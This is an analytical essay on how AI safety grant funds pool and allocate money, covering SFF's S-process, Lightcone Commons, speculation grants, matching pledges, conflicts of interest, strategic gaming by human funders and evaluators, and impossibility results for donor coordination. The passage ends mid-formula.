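If Parikh is right about the record, donors never had a very clear idea of whom they were trusting. Several managers had joined and left since 2020, and commenters told Sempere that the fund had already changed quite a lot between 2018 and 2021. A donor who chose the LTFF in 2023 because of its 2019 grants was judging it largely by the work of people who had left.

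The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, plans quarterly reports, and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says that the organization's good opinion of the LTFF does not apply to the new team, which the organization will probably evaluate in early 2027. Until then, donors can judge the new fund mainly by its plan, its staff's earlier careers, and the old managers' willingness to give it money they could have granted themselves.

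### Other ways to run a pooled fund

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund depends on one person even more openly. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, set it up in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps with money from several donors. A single decision-maker can act within days and back an unusual project without persuading a committee, but has no colleague to catch mistakes. The published figures for the fund's giving are estimates, so outsiders can hardly judge how well he chooses.

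Besides its private funds, Longview runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone can donate to. The fund only supports projects if a range of donors would find the case for them clear and convincing, and it prefers projects that benefit from having many supporters. In 2024, Longview gave over half of the fund's money to civil society groups that were helping to draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI law and needed to show that they didn't depend on any single interest. The fund's criteria make it easier for donors to see what their money supports, but would exclude many of the obscure early projects that the LTFF looked for.

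The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most elaborate procedure. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million with money from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects received funding, at most 7.5 percent of the applications.

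This reduces several of the LTFF's problems. More people examine each serious proposal, and the successful ones came from fields including economics, mathematics and cognitive science, so the programme may depend less on one small community. Several of the successful proposals came from well-known professors, though, and a first-time researcher who needs $10,000 next month would probably do better elsewhere. The programme is also too new to show whether this more careful review leads to better research.

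Coefficient Giving, which is now recruiting large outside donors, has far more specialists than the smaller funds. But staff time already limits its giving, so more donations will achieve little unless Coefficient can also hire people to spend them well.

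## How does the S-process combine many evaluators and funders?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits a temporary panel for each round, whereas a delegated fund relies on its own team, which has limited time to read proposals and whose members may share blind spots. SFF's panel members do not have to agree. Each directs part of the money, and software works out what they would fund if they took turns spending it. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process", because the software can simulate many ways of dividing the decision before anyone commits to a grant.

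### From value curves to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) described the procedure when it announced its grants for the second half of 2023. Jaan Tallinn, its main funder, chooses the evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. Each evaluator draws a marginal value function for every project she assesses, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given the money the project already has. She enters the value of the first dollar and the amount of funding at which another dollar would do no good. She can also bend the curve between those points, for instance if the first $100,000 would pay a salary and each of those dollars would be about equally useful.

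The software then lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, one of them gives a small sum, such as $1,000, to the project where she thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The project now has more money, so its next dollar is worth less to her and to everyone else who likes it. The turns continue until the money runs out.

After seeing these provisional grants, the evaluators vote on which topics to discuss, voting for as many as they like. They argue about the projects, change their curves and run the simulation again. Their values become final at the end of the last meeting.

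Funders draw the same kind of curve for evaluators. Tallinn might value the first dollar that one evaluator directs more than the first dollar that another does, but expect the first evaluator's best ideas to run out after $2 million. The software gives each $1,000 to the evaluator whose next dollar he values most, and that evaluator passes it on to a project. The result isn't binding, and funders can adjust the grants at the end. Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while the 2023 round was still running, and the S-process later recommended $223,000 for the group.

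A curve gives a funder more information than a score does. An evaluator can use it to show that a research group badly needs its first $50,000 but could do little with the next $500,000. Curves also make it easier to account for other funders' grants. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with many of the same applicants, settled its amounts first. SFF entered them into its own calculation so that applicants to both would not get too much.

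### Two evaluators and three projects

Suppose Maria and Tom each have $50,000 to divide among three projects, in steps of $10,000. Maria thinks a theory project could be a breakthrough, but Tom thinks it is worthless. Both like a software tool and mildly like a conference. The table shows how many points of value each person assigns to the first dollar given to each project.

| Project | Maria | Tom | Average |
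|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Software tool | 15 | 16 | 15.5 |
| Conference | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Each $10,000 that a project receives, from either of them, lowers the value of its next dollar by 2 points. Tom's value for the theory project simply stays at zero. The software would then run through these ten turns:

| Turn | Evaluator | Theory | Software | Conference | $10,000 goes to |
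|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria | 18 | 15 | 9 | theory |
| 2 | Tom | 0 | 16 | 11 | software |
| 3 | Maria | 16 | 13 | 9 | theory |
| 4 | Tom | 0 | 14 | 11 | software |
| 5 | Maria | 14 | 11 | 9 | theory |
| 6 | Tom | 0 | 12 | 11 | software |
| 7 | Maria | 12 | 9 | 9 | theory |
| 8 | Tom | 0 | 10 | 11 | conference |
| 9 | Maria | 10 | 9 | 7 | theory |
| 10 | Tom | 0 | 10 | 9 | software |

The theory project gets $50,000, the software tool $40,000 and the conference $10,000. If Maria had been the only evaluator, she would have put $20,000 of her $50,000 into the software tool. Because Tom funded the tool, she gave all her money to the theory project, which only she believed in.

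Maria can't get more for her favourite by scaling up all her values. If she multiplied them all by ten, the grants would stay the same, because the software only compares her values with each other.

The funder can give more turns to an evaluator he trusts more, but this changes the grants only when the extra money reaches projects the evaluators disagree about. If he preferred Maria and gave her six of the ten turns, she would spend the extra $10,000 on the software tool, and the three projects would receive the same amounts as before.

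### Strong support from one person or mild support from everyone

Ranking the same projects by average score would put the theory project last. If each project had asked for $50,000, the software tool and the conference would split the $100,000. The last column of the next table shows a third method, which averages the two evaluators' curves and then spends the money one step at a time.

| Project | S-process | Ranking by average score | Averaging the curves |
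|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project | $50,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Software tool | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Conference | $10,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

In the S-process, Tom's low opinion of the theory project doesn't reduce the money others allocate to it, because he can only decide where his own share goes. The conference does badly because it is nobody's first choice. SFF says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and warns that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

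Funding projects that one evaluator strongly favors suits a field with heavy-tailed outcomes, as long as that enthusiasm reflects the project's merit. But reviewers disagree so much about research proposals that an unusually high rating is often a mistake. If twelve evaluators judged the same project, with independent and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would on average be 1.6 standard deviations too high. A limited budget reduces this risk somewhat, because the enthusiast has to prefer the project to everything else she could fund. Discussion reduces it further if the other evaluators can point out what she has missed, but it may also lead them all to the same mistake.

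Tom can't veto the theory project even if he thinks it is dangerous, so the S-process is exposed to the unilateralist's curse, much as regranting is. He can try to persuade Maria or the funder, or he can publicly disendorse the grant, in which case SFF marks the grant with an asterisk in its announcement. No evaluator publicly disendorsed a grant in the second half of 2023.

SFF now mixes in some averaging. In 2025 its software added an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averaged the twelve human evaluators' curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the artificial evaluator directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the money. This made a large difference to some organisations with broad support. FAR AI, which does technical safety research, got $676,000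 from the artificial evaluator and only $243,000 from the twelve people. The twelve may have liked FAR AI without ranking it first, as Maria and Tom did with the conference.

### Evaluators with different briefs

SFF also tries to vary its evaluators. Since 2024 it has divided the panel into three tracks. Evaluators on the Freedom Track look for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, those on the Fairness Track look for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered, and those on the Main Track look for work on these and other values. Applicants can flag a project for a track, but every evaluator may fund any eligible application. The panel also changes from round to round, though three of the nine evaluators named in 2025 were also among the six named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

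The results for 2025 show how far the funder's trust can shift money between tracks:

| Recommended by | Evaluators | Estimate in advance | Amount | Per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6M to $12M | $15.0M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $14.0M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $1.8M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | not given | $3.6M | not applicable |

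An average Freedom Track evaluator directed nearly eight times as much money as an average Fairness Track evaluator. SFF doesn't explain the gap, but the obvious explanation is the curves Tallinn drew for the evaluators. The S-process gathers twelve people's opinions of projects, but Tallinn decides how much weight each person gets. He may be good at judging whom to trust, but if he isn't, adding evaluators won't correct the mistake.

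The tracks often backed different projects. Of the 88 recommendations in 2025, 30 got all their money from a single track, and only nine got money from all three. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships in AI safety, got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because an evaluator who likes a project may give it nothing if someone else has already funded it, just as Maria gave nothing to the software tool.

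Theoretical alignment research, which reviewers might be expected to disagree about, received funding from more than one track. The Eisenstat Research Program got $593,000 and John Wentworth's research got $258,000. Each total included at least $100,000 from each of two tracks.

### Money before the round ends

An S-process round takes six to eight months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pays some applicants early through speculation grants. Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses trusted people, called speculators, who can approve these grants at any time. SFF says most organisations get the money within a month of approval. An applicant keeps the whole speculation grant even if the panel later recommends less, and gets the difference if the panel recommends more.

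In 2025 SFF paid $6.7 million in speculation grants to organisations that its panel later recommended. Seven of them received more than the panel recommended, by a total of $590,000, or about 9 percent of the $6.7 million. That looks like a modest price for speed, although the figure excludes organisations that got a speculation grant but no recommendation. The excess can also be large for a single organisation. In the second half of 2023, the MATS training programme got a speculation grant of $885,000, while SFF's panel and Lightspeed Grants together recommended only about $346,000. MATS has since become one of the field's main sources of new researchers, so the speculator may have been right to give more.

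Speculators also largely decide which applications the panel considers. More than 95 percent of the applications that SFF's evaluators have assessed had already received a speculation grant. Evaluators can add others but rarely do. In 2026 over 200 applications reached the panel and the main round recommended 115 grants, so roughly half succeeded. Much of the rejection therefore probably happens earlier, when applications fail to get a speculation grant, and outsiders know far less about that stage than about the panel.

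### Matching pledges

Since 2025, SFF has also offered some of its money as matching pledges. For each dollar an organisation receives from other donors, SFF promises to add a set amount, such as $0.50, $1 or $3, up to a fixed total. Unlike in quadratic funding, the number of donors does not affect the size of the match.

For example, $994,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 was a matching pledge. To collect all of it, PIBBSS would have to raise $994,000 at a one-to-one match, about $331,000 at three to one, and almost $2 million at the lowest rate. SFF wants the pledges to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on its funding. In 2025, pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended, so over a quarter of the money depended on outside donors giving enough.

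Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-process because the software also counted the good that the outside money would do. This is reasonable if the pledge persuades people to give more. If donors would have given to the same organisation anyway, or would otherwise have given the money to another alignment group, the boost overstates the pledge's effect.

### Seven years of grants

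The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals and advance estimates for each round. The table sums the rounds in each year. The 2026 estimate comes from the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

| Year | Estimate in advance | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | $1M to $2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3M to $4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $17M to $22M | $19.4M |
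| 2022 | $13M to $18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M to $31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6M to $19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10M to $20M | $34.9M |
| 2026 (main round only) | $14M to $28M | about $63M |

The total for 2019 to 2025 is $146 million, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants. SFF has gone well over its highest estimate every year since 2023. Tallinn sets the final amounts only after the evaluators finish, so he may have spent more than he planned because the proposals were good. SFF's estimates may also just be cautious.

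The increase in 2026 came almost entirely from the second funder, Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's share of the main round was about what he had given the year before. The average grant rose from about $390,000 to about $550,000. SFF also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

Only part of this money pays for alignment research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86 percent and biosecurity's at 7 percent, but the AI share also covers policy, forecasting and journalism. The two largest AI grants in 2025 were $2.0 million to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute.

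SFF also lets other donors use its evaluators' work. The evaluators' curves extend beyond the sums Tallinn chose to fund, so they also indicate where additional money should go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond his budget.

### A panel short of time

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF four times, gives the most detailed recent account by an evaluator. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he says that the 2026 round had more money, better tools and much better projects than earlier ones, and that he would have been happy for his choices to receive far more funding. He also praises the participants for not trying to game the system.

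Mowshowitz's main complaint is that evaluators have too little time. SFF expects them to spend about 30 hours on a round, and the panel had over 200 applications in 2026, which leaves about nine minutes for each if the time is divided equally. Mowshowitz has sometimes worked several times as long as expected and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time". He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" because nobody can keep so many applications in their head at once.

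SFF spread its evaluators' attention thinly. If the 12 evaluators it planned for 2026 had each worked 30 hours, they would have directed $63 million at about $175,000 an hour. If they had worked three times as long, the figure would still be about $58,000 an hour, nearly four times that for a new grantmaker at Coefficient and about 29 times that for a Manifund regrantor. Many applicants were well-known organisations, which take less work to judge than newcomers. But an evaluator's private knowledge about a project can't influence the grants if they never get to that application.

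SFF requires evaluators to become familiar with every application in the round. Mowshowitz found that he had to return to all of them several times, in small chunks and with little benefit. AI tools helped, including one that suggested improvements to evaluators' notes, and he expected better software to save much more time.

He also had no solution to the problem that a marginal value function has to express everything an evaluator thinks about a project in a single curve. That includes whether the research would work, how much it would matter, whether another funder would pay for it and whether it might do harm. Two evaluators may draw the same curve for quite different reasons, and the software can't distinguish between them. Evaluators can explain their reasons in notes and discussions, but only if they have time.

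### Opening the method to other funders

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process to serve many funders at once. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the forum LessWrong and helped develop the software that SFF uses. One aim of Lightcone Commons is to stop funders from waiting for each other to pay, as Manifund's regrantors did with Timaeus.

Everyone on the platform enters a funding order, which states how they would spend their money from the first dollar to the last. An evaluator might put a research group first until it has $200,000, then alternate between that group and a training course. A funder's order can include projects, evaluators or both, and funders can bring their own evaluators. The platform aims to hold a round every three months.

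Funders don't have to commit money in advance. They can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations, simulate where their money would go, and leave if they dislike the result. At the end, each funder locks in a budget and an order. If one funder changes anything, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own final grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

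No funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka hopes this rule will let people who disagree strongly about AI still share the cost of projects they all like. But the rule also means that the other participants cannot stop a harmful project with one rich supporter, even if they all object. Lightcone may refuse to handle the payment, but the funder can still send the money directly.

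According to Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators get 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them and the platform takes another 3 percent, so a $100,000 grant costs the funder $105,000. Funders who give large amounts pay lower fees. An evaluator who directs $2 million in a round would earn up to $40,000. That pay may attract people who would never do the work for a single philanthropist, but it also gives evaluators a reason to please funders.

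The platform suits people with a lot of money and little time. Habryka wants funders who might distribute at least $50,000 in a round. He estimates that a funder would need two or three hours if she brings her own evaluator, about ten if she chooses among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 if she picks projects herself. The last estimate seems realistic, since Adam Gleave spent about 45 hours allocating his donor lottery winnings. But judging evaluators may be no easier than judging projects when the evaluators' past grants take years to show results.

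### Splitting the bill

When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose funder A has $3 million and wants a project to have $100,000, while funder B has $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. They both want to pay for the first $100,000, and A has three times as much money:

A pays 3/4 × $100,000 = $75,000

B pays 1/4 × $100,000 = $25,000

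Only B wants to pay for the next $50,000, so B covers all of it. The project gets $150,000, and each funder pays $75,000. B pays a larger share of its budget than A does, 7.5 percent compared with 2.5 percent, because B wanted a bigger grant.

If A had not wanted the project at all, B would have paid the full $150,000. The rule therefore saves B $75,000 if A admits to wanting the project. Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but good enough.

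Evaluators split costs in the same way, which would change Maria and Tom's grants. Their budgets are equal, so each would pay half of any funding that both wanted to provide. Maria wants the software tool to have at least $20,000 and would have to pay $10,000 of that, instead of leaving it all to Tom. She would have only $40,000 left for the theory project. Tom would save $10,000 and spend it on the conference:

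| Project | Taking turns | Splitting the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Theory project | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Software tool | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Conference | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Splitting the cost is fairer to Tom. It also slightly weakens the S-process's tendency to favor projects with a single strong supporter, because people with unusual tastes can no longer leave the funding of popular projects entirely to others.

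### What the platform changes for evaluators

Mowshowitz, who joined the first round as an evaluator and so stood to earn fees from it, thought Lightcone Commons would solve the problem of too many applications because evaluators don't have to look at all of them. He planned to ignore anything outside his main interests. Applicants don't need a speculation grant first. They answer four questions and can edit their answers later. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied.

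This should lead to better judgments of the projects that evaluators examine. But an application that interests nobody may get no serious attention, whereas SFF at least makes every evaluator skim every application. An unknown researcher with an unfamiliar idea would be most at risk of being overlooked. How often this happens will depend on whether the platform can recruit evaluators with varied enough interests.

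Projects that can't wait three months can apply to direct grantors, who have budgets from funders that they can spend immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors can keep making grants if the evaluators later endorse their choices, but otherwise they run out of money unless a funder gives them more. This gives grantors quick feedback in a field where results take years. However, it rewards them for predicting what evaluators will like, as the FTX Future Fund's payments to regrantors did, and a grantor who is right when the evaluators are wrong still runs out of money.

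Mowshowitz worried that the platform could damage his and other evaluators' "epistemic environment", roughly the conditions they need to form accurate views. He had become less worried because this had not happened to him at SFF.

### The first round

Lightcone Commons took applications for its first round until late August and had decided the grants by mid-November 2026. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the funders, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to contribute about $2 million. When the platform launched, Mowshowitz expected the round to distribute about $20 million. Lightcone Commons later forecast $45 million, which would be more than SFF gave in all of 2025. At the standard rates, evaluators would receive up to $900,000 from a round of that size, and the platform up to $1.35 million.

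According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, evaluators may publish their funding orders, including how much of each recommendation the funders filled. Donors could then compare what an evaluator wanted to fund with what those projects later achieved, including projects that got no money. But publication is voluntary, and evaluators who doubt their own choices have the least reason to publish.

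## How can donors, evaluators and applicants game the expert-run mechanisms?

A donor gains little by posing as many donors when experts choose the grants, because regrantors and fund managers don't base their choices on the number of donors. But funders can still hide what they want to support, evaluators can favour people they know, and applicants can tell evaluators what they want to hear. Much of this breaks no rule, and some people may do it without noticing.

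### Waiting for someone else to pay

According to Lightcone Commons, charitable funders want to be the last to fund a project so that they have more money left for the things only they care about, whereas investors want to be first into a good company because they get a larger share for their money. Manifund calls the funders' reluctance to go first "funder chicken".

Splitting the cost reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose funders A and B have equal budgets, and A wants a project to have $50,000 while B wants it to have $100,000. They split the first $50,000 equally and B covers the rest, so B pays $75,000. If B leaves the project out of its funding order, A pays the first $50,000 alone. B saves $75,000, while the project loses only $50,000.

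The first $25,000 that B pays therefore adds nothing to the project's funding and only reduces what A pays. Unless B values what A would do with the $25,000 saved, B gains by dropping the project whenever $75,000 spent elsewhere would do more good than the project's second $50,000. B could also drop the project during the round and send it $50,000 afterwards. The project would still get $100,000, but A would pay $25,000 more.

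Some funders wait for others to give first because they want reassurance, not because they want to save money. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) criticises foundations that support only those with a "seal of approval" from another funder they trust, and urges them to take pride in going first. Waiting for an expert can be sensible in a field that few donors can judge, but a project gets nothing if every funder waits.

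Funders who insist on going last also give applicants a bad incentive. Suppose a research group has $200,000 and two possible projects that cost $200,000 each, one excellent and one mediocre. If a funder pays only for work that would not otherwise happen, the group does best to spend its own money on the mediocre project and ask for help with the excellent one. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes always insisting on being the funder of last resort as "defecting".

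### What discourages waiting

On Lightcone Commons, all funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's funding order by default. If funder B drops a project that its own evaluator ranks highly, funder A may notice and cut its support too before the round closes, so B can't rely on A to pay. According to *Lightcone Commons*, if funders keep reacting to each other without settling, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. But funders also change their minds for honest reasons, and nobody can detect an interest that a funder never revealed.

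Frequent rounds help deter gaming because a funder can refuse to share costs in the next round with another who gamed the last one. This should work best among a few large funders who meet every three months. A new donor who joins for a single round has less to lose.

Large funders can also make their contributions conditional on others'. Tallinn promised the first round $10 million if other funders provided $10 million. The tentative list in July had at least $14.3 million from others. Any one of them except Moskovitz, who was listed for $5 million, could have withdrawn and the round would still have received Tallinn's money.

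A matching pledge puts pressure on small donors too. Under a one-to-one pledge, the project loses $2 for each dollar a donor holds back, compared with 67 cents for each dollar B saved in the example. The pressure is real only if the pledger would otherwise keep the money, and it weakens when large funders match each other. A commenter on the launch post thought it would be very weird to count Coefficient's grants as matching Moskovitz's other gifts. Lightcone Commons has dropped the boost that SFF gives to applicants who accept pledges.

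### The same game between evaluators

An SFF evaluator can understate the value of a project so that another evaluator spends their share of the funder's money on it. In the earlier example, Tom paid for the software tool that he and Maria both liked, so she could spend her whole $50,000 on the theory project. Suppose Tom instead gives the tool only a token value and claims that every dollar the conference receives, up to $40,000, is as valuable as the first. Maria then starts paying for the tool herself. The last two rows add up each evaluator's true values for every $10,000 step.

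| | Tom is honest | Tom misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Theory project | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Software tool | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Conference | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Value to Tom | 63 points | 74 points |
| Value to Maria | 127 points | 111 points |

Tom has to predict what Maria will do, but the provisional grants give him a good idea. Predicting how much money he will direct is harder, because the funders decide that at the end. They can also give him less, or not invite him back.

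Mowshowitz saw many opportunities for such tactics in his first SFF round, in 2021, but thought everyone had tried to cooperate. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he says that people can game the S-process somewhat, but not without making it obvious, and that SFF shuts out those who try. Tom's lie would probably be obvious if he had praised the tool in a meeting, but a smaller lie might not be.

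Honest mistakes can look much like gaming. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by an evaluator in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after the critic objected. An evaluator who thought he might be this colleague replied that the figures made more sense in context, but he endorsed the rest of the critique.

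### Friends, housemates and colleagues

The people best placed to judge an alignment project often know its founders. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers proposed rules for these relationships in *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy they published for comment. The table compares the draft with Manifund's rules, Coefficient Giving's policy and SFF's procedure as Mowshowitz described it in 2021.

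| Funder | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (draft) | Managers withdraw from decisions about close family and current or recent partners. They publicly disclose ties to housemates, close friends and major collaborators, but can still vote. |
| Manifund | Regrantors may fund their own projects. Staff check these grants more closely and can veto them. |
| SFF | Evaluators declare conflicts and the panel votes on them. An evaluator with a conflict can answer questions but can't fund the applicant. |
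| Coefficient Giving | Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The legal team handles conflicts that no specific rule covers. |

Manifund's rules are the most permissive, but its regrantors must publish their reasons, so donors can see when a regrantor has funded her own project. Coefficient's rule on shares matters more as AI companies go public, because a grant to a company's critic could affect the grantmaker's savings.

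Several commenters thought the Long-Term Future Fund's draft conflict-of-interest policy was too lax. One wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and current collaborators. Another pointed out that a manager who withdraws can still tell the others what she knows. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and those managers were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole team could spend at most an hour on each grant. If the best-informed manager withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take her word for it, and her bias would influence the decision without anyone noticing.

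A small calculation supports part of Habryka's argument. Suppose a manager overrates a friend's project by one point on average, and her errors have variance 1. Her expected squared error is 1² + 1 = 2. A colleague who doesn't know the applicant has no bias, but his errors have variance 4. The manager's judgment is still more accurate than her colleague's, and combining the two with two-thirds of the weight on hers lowers the expected squared error to 1.33. This is close to Habryka's suggestion that a conflicted manager's vote should count for less but still count.

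But nobody can measure the bias, and if it were two points, the colleague's judgment would be better than hers. Unlike random errors, the bias also doesn't average out over many grants, so a fund could favour the same circle of people for years. EA Funds later adopted an internal policy with nearly the opposite defaults, under which managers normally withdrew but did not have to disclose anything publicly. Donors then faced fewer biased votes but had less information for judging the fund.

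The Long-Term Future Fund created another conflict of interest when it closed and sent much of its remaining money through the platform of one of its managers, Habryka. Lightcone waived its fees on this money, which would have been about $100,000 at standard rates on the planned $2 million. The contribution still helped the platform, because it counted towards the $10 million that Tallinn had asked other funders to provide. A commenter on the fund's announcement welcomed the waiver, but thought the more important conflict was that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing the grants. The commenter considered this unavoidable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

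In 2021 Mowshowitz had to withdraw from SFF's decision about Lightcone because of his ties to it, and he believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. In 2025 he told his readers that Lightcone was his top choice for donations, and disclosed a board seat at its former parent organisation and long friendships with its staff. He has since become an evaluator on Lightcone's platform. He has been open about these ties, but readers can't know how much the friendships affect his judgment.

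Recusal also doesn't stop two evaluators from funding each other's organisations in exchange. The first evaluators to join Lightcone Commons included the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the chief strategy officer of Epoch AI and Habryka, all of whom work for organisations that could seek grants. Nobody seems to have documented such a trade, and it would be hard to distinguish from two experts sincerely admiring each other's work.

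### Fees for moving money

An evaluator on Lightcone Commons who advises a funder to keep $1 million for a better opportunity gives up her 2 percent fee, or $20,000. This may encourage evaluators to recommend spending even when good projects are scarce. In SFF's 2021 round, evaluators could recommend holding money back, and Mowshowitz thought that any of them, if given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it.

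The fee also rewards evaluators for exaggerating, because an evaluator can increase her share by convincing funders that she has found many excellent projects. A fixed fee would remove this incentive, but it would also pay evaluators whom funders ignore as much as those they trust.

### What applicants learn to do

Mowshowitz's 2021 account includes advice on how to get money from the S-process, which he distinguished from how he wanted applicants to behave. The advice was to ask for a lot of money, have a believable plan for spending it, and fit a familiar story about how the work helps. Applicants should also know insiders, though not so closely that evaluators have to withdraw, and avoid getting caught lying or doing anything that makes evaluators uncomfortable. One organisation received substantially less because it had relied on a faulty calculation of its impact and had not corrected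 it when told of the error.

Asking for more worked because of how the software drew the curves. By default, a project's value fell in a straight line from its first dollar to the last dollar it could use. If the first dollar is worth v, the project can use at most L dollars, and the evaluator stops when the next dollar is worth c, the project receives

L × (1 − c/v)

With v = 10 and c = 5, a project that could use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000. Evaluators could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't come close to doing so fully.

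In 2021 SFF had more money than good places to put it, so an applicant mostly had to be good enough. By 2025 Mowshowitz found more strong applicants than SFF could support. This competition raises the cut-off, c, in the formula, which makes exaggerating a project's quality, v, more rewarding. Raising v from 10 to 11 increases the grant by 9 percent when c is 5 and by 36 percent when c is 8.

Lightcone Commons has removed some of these incentives. Its funding orders state amounts directly, so a large request should no longer stretch the curve automatically. It also dropped the speculation-grant requirement, so knowing a speculator matters less. Staff give each application several star ratings and a score from Pangram, software that detects AI-written text. A commenter asked how much the staff's own criteria would influence where the money goes.

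The short application makes it easier to apply with a weak project. SFF's operator defended its much longer form by arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications. The critic of SFF thought the length also kept promising projects away.

Applicants who know insiders still have an advantage. Busy evaluators rely on what they already know and on people they trust, and a regranting applicant may need to convince only one person. Tallinn created SFF partly so he could truthfully tell acquaintances that the decisions weren't his to make. This protects him from lobbying but gives people a reason to lobby the evaluators instead.

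### Why no rule can prevent all of this

Economists have asked whether a better rule could make honesty the best strategy for donors. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who have already set money aside and need to divide it between projects. A division is efficient if no other division would make one donor better off without making another worse off. A rule resists misreporting if no donor can gain by lying about what they value.

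They describe an earlier proof by Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker that these two properties conflict with even a very weak form of fairness, namely that every donor sees some money go to at least one project she approves of. The proof covers donors who either approve of a project or don't, and who care only about the total that reaches projects they approve of. Each of these rules has two of the three properties:

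| Rule | Efficient | Fair to each donor | Resists misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything to the project whose supporters gave the most | yes | no | yes |
| Split each donor's gift equally among the projects she approves of | no | yes | yes |
| Maximise the product of the donors' satisfaction, weighted by their gifts | yes | yes | no |

The conflict arises only with at least five donors of this kind. For smaller groups, a result in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) implies that one rule has all three properties. Under this rule, the donors take turns narrowing down the list of projects, and the results are averaged over every possible order of donors.

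Three donors are enough if they like some projects more than others. Suppose each gives $1 and has a favourite project worth 1 point per dollar to her and nothing to the others. A shared project is worth 0.9 points per dollar to all three. A fair rule here spends each donor's dollar only on projects she says she values, and treats donors in the same position alike.

An efficient rule can't fund two favourites at once, because moving one cent from each to the shared project would take 0.01 points from each favourite's supporter but give every donor 0.018. A fair rule can't fund just one favourite, since all three donors are in the same position. The whole $3 therefore goes to the shared project, and each donor gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points.

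Suppose one donor claims to value only her favourite project. Her dollar then has to go to that project. The other two donors are still in identical positions, so their $2 goes to the shared project. She gets 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 points, more than she got by being honest. She therefore gains by lying under any rule that is efficient and fair in this sense.

| Donors who hide their interest | Points for each who hides it | Points for each honest donor |
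|---|---|---|
| 0 | none hide it | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | none are honest |

Manifund's name for the waiting game fits because each donor would like to be the only one who holds out, but does better by paying if another donor is already holding out.

### Donors who want every project to do well

Brandt and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming different preferences. Their donors judge a division by the worst-funded project they support, after adjusting for how much they value each one:

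satisfaction = the smallest value of (project's funding ÷ donor's value for it)

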